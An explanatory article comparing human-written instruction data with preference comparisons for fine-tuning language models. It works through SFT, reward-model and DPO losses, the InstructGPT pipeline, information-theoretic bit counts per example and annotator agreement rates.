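# Human-written instructions and human preferences as data for fine-tuning language models

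## What are instruction data and preference data?

Instruction data and preference data are two kinds of examples that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is in a given text. Developers first train it on a very large body of ordinary text. The resulting *base model* continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, to make it answer more reliably.

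Instruction data pair a *prompt*, the request or question given to the model, with an answer for the model to imitate. Preference data consist of *comparisons*, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. People can supply the prompts, the answers and the judgements, but few datasets get all three from people.

### One prompt, two annotators

In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". An annotator producing instruction data might reply, "Air scatters the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long red ones." She has to know the physics, choose a level of detail and keep to one sentence. Her reply is a *written answer*, which much of the literature calls a "demonstration".

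An annotator who produces preference data sees the same prompt with two replies already written and only has to choose between them. In Lambert's example, one reply names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter blue light more, while the other says vaguely that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first.

| Field | Instruction record | Preference record |
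| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence |
| Answer to imitate | "Air scatters the short blue wavelengths…" (the annotator's words) | none |
| Chosen answer | none | The Rayleigh scattering sentence (a model's words) |
| Rejected answer | none | The vague sentence (a model's words) |

A preference record leaves out the annotator's reasons, and usually how strongly she preferred one answer. Some interfaces do collect the strength, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. But developers commonly reduce the rating to which answer was preferred before training on it. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep the strength by requiring a larger score gap for strongly preferred answers. The Llama 3 team dropped this after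 seeing diminishing gains.

"Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that answer to one alternative, so it may still be wrong. If both replies had attributed the sky's colour to reflections from the sea, the annotator could still have picked the clearer one, and the record would have the same form.

Models usually write both answers in a comparison. Developers prefer to use answers from the model they are training or a close relative of it, because each model family has its own typical phrasing and errors. Such data are called *on-policy*. *Synthetic data* is the broader term for prompts, answers or judgements that a model produced. Even when humans make all the judgements in a preference dataset, the answers are usually synthetic, so "human data" is an ambiguous label for it.

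### From records to training

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is defined differently for each kind of record. In the formulas, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of a given answer, token by token. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for one answer of $T$ tokens is

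$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next answer token, given the prompt and all earlier answer tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens the model rated unlikely have the most influence on training. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of instruction tuning, divides the sum over the whole dataset by the number of answer tokens, so that every token has the same weight.

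Base models learn from this same loss, but in SFT, according to the RLHF Book, developers normally mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count. The prompt still determines which topics and tasks the training covers, but the model does not learn to write it. SFT also treats everything in the answer as correct. If the annotator makes a factual error, the loss pushes the model towards the error as hard as towards the rest of the sentence.

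A comparison offers no single text to copy, so developers need a rule that links verdicts to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser") depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

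Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. It assumes that everyone's judgments reflect a single scale, which is a strong assumption when people want different things.

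A *reward model* is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number per answer in place of next-token probabilities. Developers fit it by making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which gives a loss for each pair of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This amounts to ordinary two-way classification. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model gives both answers the same score, 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point lower.

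The reward model can then grade answers that no person has seen. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

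Here, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it frozen before this stage. The second term, a KL divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the model could begin to produce kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

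RLHF keeps several models running and generates text throughout training, which makes it expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The goal above has an exact solution, which takes the old model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

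The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to estimate. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains of the reward is a score that comes from the language model's own probabilities:

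$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) puts this score into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

DPO trains the model to raise the chosen answer's probability, relative to its starting value, more than the rejected answer's. Each pair has a weight that starts at one half, shrinks as the model shifts toward the chosen answer, and grows if it shifts toward the rejected one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more. SFT, by contrast, always trains the model to make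 its one answer more likely. *Preference fine-tuning* means any training on comparisons, whether with RLHF or DPO.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

The standard early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

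They began with SFT on written answers, using a training set of 12,725 prompts, of which contractors had written 11,295 and customers 1,430. Contractors wrote most of them because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, and the team needed some to train a first model. The total somewhat overstates the variety of the prompts, because contractors often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the team made multiple training items from it by sampling different sets of those examples. Many of the answers were also short. Answers to contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, with a median of 18, and answers to customers' prompts averaged 88.

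For the reward model, contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers for each of 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, leaving ties aside. The pairs from one prompt are not independent, since someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Because of this, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

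In the last step, they trained the language model on 31,144 customer prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model answered these prompts and the reward model scored its answers. People did not write or judge any of them. Contractors preferred the resulting model to the one trained only with SFT.

| InstructGPT training set | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
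| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 12,725 | 89% contractors, 11% customers | Contractors | Nobody |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 20% contractors, 80% customers | Models | Contractors |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | The model in training | The reward model |

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a later move, around 2024, to SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This reinforcement learning became the main part of the recipe with DeepSeek R1 in 2025. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then train one general model to match the relevant specialist, token by token, on text that the general model writes.

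InstructGPT also shows that the phrase "human instructions" is ambiguous. In the narrow sense an instruction is the prompt, and people wrote the prompts in all three sets. Many writers instead mean the answers, which people wrote only in the SFT set, and others mean both. A dataset with human prompts and machine answers is therefore a "human instruction" dataset if the phrase refers to prompts, but synthetic if it refers to answers. If the prompts are masked from the loss, the model trains only on machine-written text. People also speak of "human preference data" as if a person had made the whole record, when the person has usually supplied only the judgment of the answers.

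### What "signal" can mean

Han and colleagues rate the likely quality of hand-made instruction data as high, that of data distilled from a stronger model as medium, and that of data a model generates and refines for itself as variable. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. A common rule of thumb holds that human-written instructions carry the most signal per example and preferences carry less. The ratings come close to the first claim, but they cannot support the second because they compare only ways of making instruction data.

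In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert disputes even the first half. He writes that synthetic answers have "largely won" for SFT because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which nearly reverses the order. However, the fact that laboratories guard this data is weak evidence of how much a single comparison teaches a model. They might value the data because it is hard to collect well or because rivals cannot copy it.

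Dataset sizes also do not show whether a written answer teaches a model more than a comparison does. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert recalls an old rule of 10,000 good instructions to 100,000 preferences, drawn from works he now considers out of date. The ratio need not mean that a written answer is worth ten comparisons, since relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

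"Signal" has at least three meanings here, which causes much of the trouble. One is *information per example*, meaning how far a single record narrows down what the model should do. The written sentence about the sky specifies every token of a reply, while the verdict only picks one of two replies. But the base model may already have given most of those tokens a high probability, so it may learn little from them, and the verdict may identify a fault that the model really has.

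Another meaning is *reliability*, or how far one can trust the record. A long answer with a mistake in it contains a lot of information, but some of that information is harmful. The usual measure of reliability for comparisons is the *agreement rate*, which is how often two annotators give the same verdict on the same pair. Written answers have no such simple measure, because two competent people can answer the same question in different words without disagreeing.

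Someone with a budget probably cares most about the model's *improvement per dollar*. Researchers often measure improvement by *win rate*, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Data that carries less information per example can still give more improvement per dollar if it is cheap enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a comparison improves the model a fifth as much as a written answer does but costs a tenth as much. Comparisons would then give twice the improvement for the same money.

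## How much can a model learn from one written answer or one comparison?

Information is measured in bits. If a model gives an event probability $p$, observing that event provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin toss provides one bit, and an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance provides about ten. The SFT loss on a token is the same quantity with a natural logarithm, so dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits.

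### Counting the bits

Suppose an annotator writes a 300-token answer, and the model's loss on it averages 1.5 bits per token. The answer then carries 450 bits. The 1.5 is an assumption and may be high. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how few parameters fine-tuning needs, puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at about 1 bit per token. At that rate, the answer would carry 300 bits.

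A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If one outcome was already 95% likely, the average falls to 0.29 bits. The unlikely outcome would carry 4.3 bits, but it occurs only one time in twenty.

One written answer seems to contain as much information as 450 or more comparisons. That ratio assumes that the written answers are long and that people compare one pair at a time, but InstructGPT's written answers were short and its contractors ranked several answers at once. There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ answers, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. A ranking of nine answers therefore carries at most about half a bit for each of its 36 pairs, because the pairs are not independent.

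InstructGPT's written answers averaged about 44 tokens, or 65 bits at the same assumed rate. A ranking of nine answers could hold more than a quarter as many bits as a typical written answer. The 12,725 written answers come to about 830,000 bits. The 33,207 rankings come to at most 150,000 bits if each covered four answers, or 610,000 if each covered nine. The rankings probably held fewer bits in total than the written answers, but not hundreds of times fewer.

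### Which words does the training change?

The two kinds of record also differ in how precisely they direct the training. The *gradient* of a loss shows how to adjust each parameter to change the loss fastest, and for SFT it has one term per token:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each token in a written answer is a separate training target. At each position, training raises the score of the annotator's token and lowers the scores of all other tokens in the vocabulary. The size of the push on the annotator's token is one minus its current probability, so a token the model already rated at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, and one it rated at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99.

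The DPO gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues derive, looks quite different:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

The bracket is the difference between two whole-answer gradients, and a single number, $\beta w$, multiplies it. Each gradient is a sum over tokens, but every token gets the same multiplier. In the example about the sky, "Rayleigh" and "the" get equal credit for the win. Nothing in the record marks "and stuff" as the probable reason the other answer lost.

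If two answers open with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel, which leaves only the text after the answers diverge. A pair that differs only in the last clause therefore locates the fault much better than two answers written independently.

Large numbers of pairs also help. If vague phrases appear more often in losing answers, the training pushes against them add up over the dataset, while pushes on neutral words tend to cancel. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where the signal from features that correlate with reward accumulates over repeated samples. So a model can learn which words matter from verdicts on whole answers, but it needs many of them.

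An experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* suggests how much more efficiently a model can learn from detailed feedback. A small "student" model wrote solutions to maths problems, and a stronger "teacher" model graded each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student had already trained on 400,000 prompts with model-written solutions and scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. With token-by-token grades, it reached 70% after about 150 training steps. Thinking Machines estimated by extrapolation that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The higher figure includes the compute the teacher would use to write the solutions.

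Alibaba's Qwen team had similarly compared token-by-token grading with reinforcement learning that gave one reward per solution. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same problems after 17,920 hours of processor time, while token-by-token grading reached 74.4% after 1,800. Both methods trained on the student's own solutions, so the finer grading is the most likely reason for the shorter processor time. But SFT also has a target for every token, and Thinking Machines estimates that it takes about as much computation as reinforcement learning. Detailed feedback seems to help most when it concerns answers that the model would write itself.

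Detailed grades can also be wrong. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports substantial noise in teacher models' token-level grades, and *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that a teacher may penalise some tokens heavily for style alone. Human-written answers have the same problem because the loss also pushes the model towards the annotator's phrasing habits.

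### Even pairs and lopsided pairs

How much a comparison reveals depends on which two answers the annotator sees. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which reflects how much one observation sharpens an estimate on average. Here the quantity to estimate is the difference between two answers' scores, $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Under Bradley-Terry, the first answer wins with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Let $v$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the verdict is

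$$\ell(\Delta) = v \log p + (1-v)\log(1-p),$$

and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ works out at $v - p$. The Fisher information is the variance of that slope:

$$I(\Delta) = p(1-p).$$

| Chance that the better answer wins | Score difference | Average bits per verdict | Fisher information | Comparisons needed to match one even pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 |
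| 73% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 25 |

After $n$ verdicts on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. A hundred verdicts give a standard error of 0.2 points for an evenly matched pair and 0.46 for a pair in which one answer is preferred 95% of the time. Pairs of an excellent answer and a terrible one are easy to judge, but they help little in measuring the difference.

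The slope $v - p$ also sets the size of the push when a developer trains a reward model, with the model's own estimate in place of $p$. If the model gives the first answer a 95% chance of being preferred, the push is 0.05 when the annotator prefers that answer and 0.95 when the annotator prefers the other. A verdict that contradicts a confident estimate therefore influences training far more than one that confirms it, even if the annotator made a mistake.

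The formula does not imply that developers should collect only near-ties. It uses the true chance of winning, but a reward model can confidently predict the wrong winner. The pair then looks lopsided to the developer, even though it would be very useful to show to an annotator. If two answers really are about equally good, it hardly matters which one the model gives, so the verdict is useful mainly for learning about features that other answers share.

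### How the error falls as comparisons accumulate

A reward model has to score answers that nobody compared, so the theory has to cover more than a single pair. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, $r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. For a language model, the features would be the numbers that feed into its last layer, held fixed. A developer fits the weights to $n$ verdicts with the usual reward-model loss. In the simplest case, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

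$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}}.$$

$C$ is a constant, $L$ limits the size of the features, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. The factor $\gamma$ is the Fisher information $p(1-p)$ for a pair whose scores differ by $LB$, so the guarantee weakens as the range of possible scores widens.

The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of comparisons needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Developers can't use the theorem to calculate how many comparisons to collect, because it doesn't give a value for $C$ and real reward models usually adjust their features during training.

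The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the bound measures error only in the ways the compared answers differed. If both answers in every pair were equally polite, the estimated weight on politeness could be badly wrong and the bound would still hold.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which always picking the one with the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. This happens because an answer that the data barely cover can get a high score by chance. A more cautious rule ranks answers by the lowest score that is still plausible given the data, and its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. RLHF's penalty for moving far from the starting model has a similar purpose, and Zhu and colleagues present their result as a theoretical reason for it.

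Zhu and colleagues also find that InstructGPT's developers could have learned more from their rankings. With enough data, treating a whole ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on, gives a less variable estimate than splitting the ranking into pairs, although splitting does eventually lead to the right weights. People also struggle to compare many things at once, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven options, two fewer than InstructGPT's maximum.

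Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, represent possible answers as points in a network instead of using the weighted sum. Some links between points come from comparisons, and others come from similarities learned in pretraining. A reward model can then infer preferences about new answers in several steps. If A beat B, and a new answer C closely resembles B, then A would probably beat C too.

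On this view, the value of a comparison depends partly on the other comparisons in the dataset. Qiu and colleagues had a model write its answers as branches of a tree, so many answers shared an opening before diverging. In their theory, comparing such answers can reduce the reward model's uncertainty by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the dataset. The method had an average win rate of 65% against baselines on three language tasks. DPO's gradient terms for the shared opening would cancel in these pairs, but this method trains a separate reward model.

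### One bit per attempt

Much of the recent argument about how many bits a model can learn from an example concerns reinforcement learning. In *policy-gradient* methods, such as PPO, the model writes an answer, and training raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer according to its *advantage*. In the simplest version, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward for answers to that prompt. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman argues that a model learns only about one bit per attempt from such training, however long the answer is.

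The update is $G = S \cdot A$, where $S$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and $A$ is the advantage. The model can compute $S$ without the reward, so only $A$ provides new information about which answers earn it. Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so $G$ contains no more information about the reward than $A$ does. If $A$ has $m$ distinguishable values, that is at most $\log_2 m$ bits, even though the gradient has billions of entries.

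Schulman tested a consequence of the argument with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's parameters and trains small added matrices. His team trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, or around 320,000 bits if each attempt supplies one. The smallest LoRA for the model had about 3 million parameters, which should have been ample room for those bits, and it matched training of the full model. With SFT on large datasets, small LoRAs fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity. These results are good evidence that the number of bits predicts how much storage training needs, but they do not show how useful each bit is.

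Schulman also notes that one bit is an upper limit, since a model that never receives a reward learns nothing. He thinks the argument may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because a method that also trained the model to predict its surroundings might learn much more from each attempt.

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score with many possible values, so the language model may learn more than one bit per answer. But this is information about the reward model. By the same inequality, if the reward model learned from 100,000 comparisons, even a billion of its scores contain at most 100,000 bits of information about the results of those comparisons.

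The reward model can still apply what it learns from those bits to an unlimited number of new answers, as long as they stay close to the answers in its training data. Scoring each one takes some computing time. Suppose the model learns from the comparisons that people prefer answers that admit uncertainty. That preference takes few bits to express but affects how the model scores answers to thousands of prompts that no annotator saw.

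### Why more bits need not mean more improvement

A model would need all 450 bits in a written answer only to reproduce it exactly, which few users want. At 1.5 bits per token, the annotator's sentence about blue wavelengths carries a little over 20 bits. If a thousand other sentences would have served equally well and the model assigned them all the same probability, about ten of those bits only specify which phrasing the annotator chose. Thinking Machines likewise warns that a dataset's loss overstates the capacity a model needs to learn what carries over to new text.

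The number of bits in a training signal predicts learning well when every bit matters. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports a toy test in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. In theory, a model trained on the number itself needs a fixed number of examples, while one trained only on "right" or "wrong" feedback needs more examples as $N$ grows. The results of 60 training runs fitted this prediction. But a random number is a poor stand-in for an answer to a user's question because, unlike the answer, it cannot be paraphrased.

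*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues instead that the relevance of the bits matters more than their number. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within a few hundred or thousand steps, and sometimes within ten, though it should barely work if the number of bits were what counted. According to the essay, this is because its few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern words that don't affect the outcome. The essay also reports that repeated SFT on a model's own successful answers does worse than policy-gradient training, even though SFT has a target for every token. It offers no data for this, and it assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want, although human comparisons can fall well short of that.

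Morris and colleagues tested the idea more directly by limiting how much a model could store. They let training change only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The task was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, on which the model scored 76% before this training.

| Numbers that training could change | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
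| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needed an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues favour the explanation that a written solution does not indicate which of its features matter, so SFT has to use some of its limited storage on incidental wording. Rewards separate the relevant features from the incidental ones, because only the relevant features correlate with success.

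The result supports the claim that a few targeted bits can be more useful than many general ones, but the experiment did not test human comparisons. The reward came from checking the final answer against a key, which is much more reliable than a person's opinion. Morris and colleagues also suspect that the model already knew the mathematics and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Elsewhere they quote another team's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2% before training, so part of the 15-point gain may come from how the model presented its answers. Wasted storage also matters much less in ordinary fine-tuning, which changes millions or billions of parameters.

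How well the model already does the task probably matters more. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the model's possible answers to a prompt are good, and each answer is equally likely to be good. One good answer then provides $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits of information about which answers are good, regardless of its length. A right-or-wrong verdict on one of the model's own answers provides $-\alpha\log_2\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha)$ bits on average.

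| Share of the model's answers that are good | Bits from one good written answer | Bits from a verdict on the model's own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

These figures are heavily simplified, since answers are not just good or bad, and a comparison between two bad answers still has a winner. But they suggest that the advantage of written answers over comparisons can disappear, and even reverse, as the model improves. The advantage is huge on a task that the model almost always fails. Once the model usually succeeds, it learns little from another good answer, while a comparison can reveal which of its habits still cause problems.

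The advantage of written answers is clearest with facts that were not in the model's earlier training data. If a shop accepts returns for 45 days, one written answer can contain that number, while a comparison can reward it only if the model happens to guess it. Thinking Machines had this problem when it built an assistant for its staff. The pretrained model could only guess at the contents of the company's internal documents, so the team first trained it on them.

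## How consistent are the people who write and compare answers?

Annotators make mistakes both when they write answers and when they compare them, and they often want different things. The bit counts above hold only if every verdict identifies the better answer and every written answer is worth imitating. Researchers have measured these errors and differences far more often for comparisons than for written answers.

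### How often do annotators agree?

Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so only agreement above 50% is evidence of consistency. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. The test screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text, which don't necessarily make two people agree on ordinary prompts.

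Anthropic's figure of about 63% instead measures how often crowdworkers' choices matched those of Anthropic's own researchers, on about 320 examples (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The examples mixed ordinary requests for help with *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic had selected the crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, not their choices, because it expected good writers to be good judges. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, but suspect that the sample was unrepresentative.

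Earlier teams also struggled to get annotators to judge answers as the researchers did. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one team had people choose among four options, where chance agreement is 25%. Its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. A later team gave its annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and its researchers and annotators agreed 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so there was little room for more training to help.

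Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Presumably, some of the disagreement about overall preference was about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

### From agreement rates to bits

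Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that two annotators each pick it with probability $q$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

If either answer was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a single verdict then provides

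$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information about which one it is. A perfect annotator provides one bit and a coin-tosser provides none.

| Who was compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy $q$ | Bits per verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, second group of contractors | 77.3% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, training contractors | 72.6% | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.81 | 0.29 |
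| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.5% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.7% | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The number of bits of information in each verdict falls much faster than the agreement rate. At 73% agreement, it takes nearly three verdicts to get one bit, and at 63% it takes five.

These figures are rough because none of the assumptions holds exactly. The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful for Anthropic's figure, which compares researchers with crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would have been right 63% of the time, and each of their verdicts would have provided only 0.05 bits of information.

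The formula also treats every pair as equally difficult. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and annotators can only guess on the other half. They would agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to 0.40 bits, while the true average would be 0.50 bits. But in the obvious pairs one answer is much better than the other, so verdicts on them may teach a model little.

When annotators share a weakness, their judgments are not independent, and their shared mistakes raise agreement without adding information. For example, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

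Independent mistakes do less damage than readers might expect from the table. If annotators pick the better answer 75% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices underestimates how much better that answer is, but with enough data the model should still score it higher. In Anthropic's sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' choices.

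The same arithmetic suggests that developers should usually collect one verdict on each of many pairs. At an accuracy of 0.84, three verdicts on one pair provide about 0.70 bits in total, while one verdict on each of three pairs provides 1.07. But developers need some repeated verdicts to measure agreement and identify careless annotators.

### How filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets look much more consistent, but they use a different measure, *quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa*, and their highest figures come after a lot of filtering. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The quadratic weighting penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. One therefore cannot convert a kappa into an agreement rate or use it in the formula above.

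Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators rate individual answers. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings for each answer. Dropping prompts on which those three still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. By then, the team and its contractor had discarded about half of the annotations.

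Annotators also compared the two answers to each prompt directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after similar filtering, and 0.878 after also removing the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a larger dataset, for which the researchers recruited specialists in science, coding and various languages. They too kept the three closest verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement.

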